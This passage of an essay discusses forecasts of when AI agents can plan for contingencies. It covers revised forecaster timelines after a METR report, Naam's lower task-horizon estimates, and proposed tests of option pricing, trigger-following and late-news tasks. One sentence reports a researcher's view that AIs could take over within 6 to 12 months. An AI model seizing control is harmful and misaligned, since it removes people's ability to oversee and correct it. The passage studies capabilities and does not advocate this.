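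Nobody has seen an agent do contingency planning on a large scale. In the simulated software company, a nearly fixed rule earned more than any language model. Preparation also fails when something happens that nobody listed. So the predictability limit does restrict planning, but much more for planners who need a precise forecast than for those who need only a short list of possibilities and a clear signal.

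### Where forecasters stand

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after METR published a report on research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the use of AI in research.

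If the acceleration continues, assuming a constant doubling time gives dates that are too late. But a forecaster shouldn't simply halve the table's 28 months, because the four-month doubling time may already include some of the acceleration. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

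The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, was among those that updated their forecasts. Zvi, who writes a widely read blog on AI, implies in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group now thinks a system able to fully automate AI research will more likely than not exist in 2027. He puts the chance somewhat below 50% himself. He also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause.

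Naam argues that such forecasts greatly overrate what agents can do in practice. Using data published by Google and OpenAI, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He thinks the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

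A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate, so the dispute is about the growth rate. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's figures for harder tasks look better. In March, agents completed 23% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, so the horizon at 23% success more than doubled in seven months.

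Both findings can be true. Agents may be getting much better at hard tasks while still failing some short ones for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a vague request or a broken tool. The failures on short tasks may be more worrying for a forecast of long plans, because a year-long project contains many short tasks.

None of these estimates directly measures preparation. A forecaster could accept Naam's figures and still expect agents to plan well once they become reliable. Another could accept the AI Futures Project's dates but doubt that the resulting systems would run a company well for ten years.

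### Signs that should move a forecast

A behavior is evidence of contingency planning only if agents that can plan for contingencies show it more often than agents that can't. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 20% chance of having this ability. If nearly every agent would buy a cheap backup, seeing the model buy one leaves the estimate at about 20%. If the model instead passes a harder test, which real planners pass 90% of the time and other agents pass 25% of the time, the estimate rises to 47%. A second independent pass raises it to 76%.

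The price an agent will pay for an option is a good basis for such a test, because a real planner pays more when the information it expects to receive is reliable. Companies that use agents could look for this pattern in ordinary records, such as payments for reserved computing capacity or for the right to cancel a contract.

Written triggers are also easy to check if the record is dated. An agent might write in March that it will close a product line if fewer than 200 customers have renewed by September. An auditor can then check whether it did. Triggers that require an unwelcome step, such as closing a project the agent has praised for months, are more informative than triggers for continuing. The agent should be free to override a trigger, but it should record what it has since learned that justifies doing so.

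It is harder to judge whether an agent drops a plan at the right time. Evaluators need to count both failures to respond to new information and overreactions to noise, such as abandoning plans after every bad week. They could send an agent some true signals and some false ones, and check whether its willingness to change plans depends on how reliable each source has been.

Agents could pass all these tests on small decisions and still fail on large ones, so forecasters also need to know whether preparation improves as the task horizon grows. An evaluator could build two versions of each long task. In the ordinary version, the agent has the full specification from the start. In the late-news version, the agent knows that it will learn a fact affecting the design halfway through, after a step that is hard to undo, and knows what that fact could be.

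Comparing an agent's horizons on the two versions would show how much its ability depends on having the information early. If the horizon on the version with late information were an eighth of the ordinary one, and stayed at an eighth in newer models, contingency planning would be three doublings behind, or about a year if horizons double every four months. If the fraction kept shrinking, METR's trend would be a poor guide to when agents could plan years ahead.
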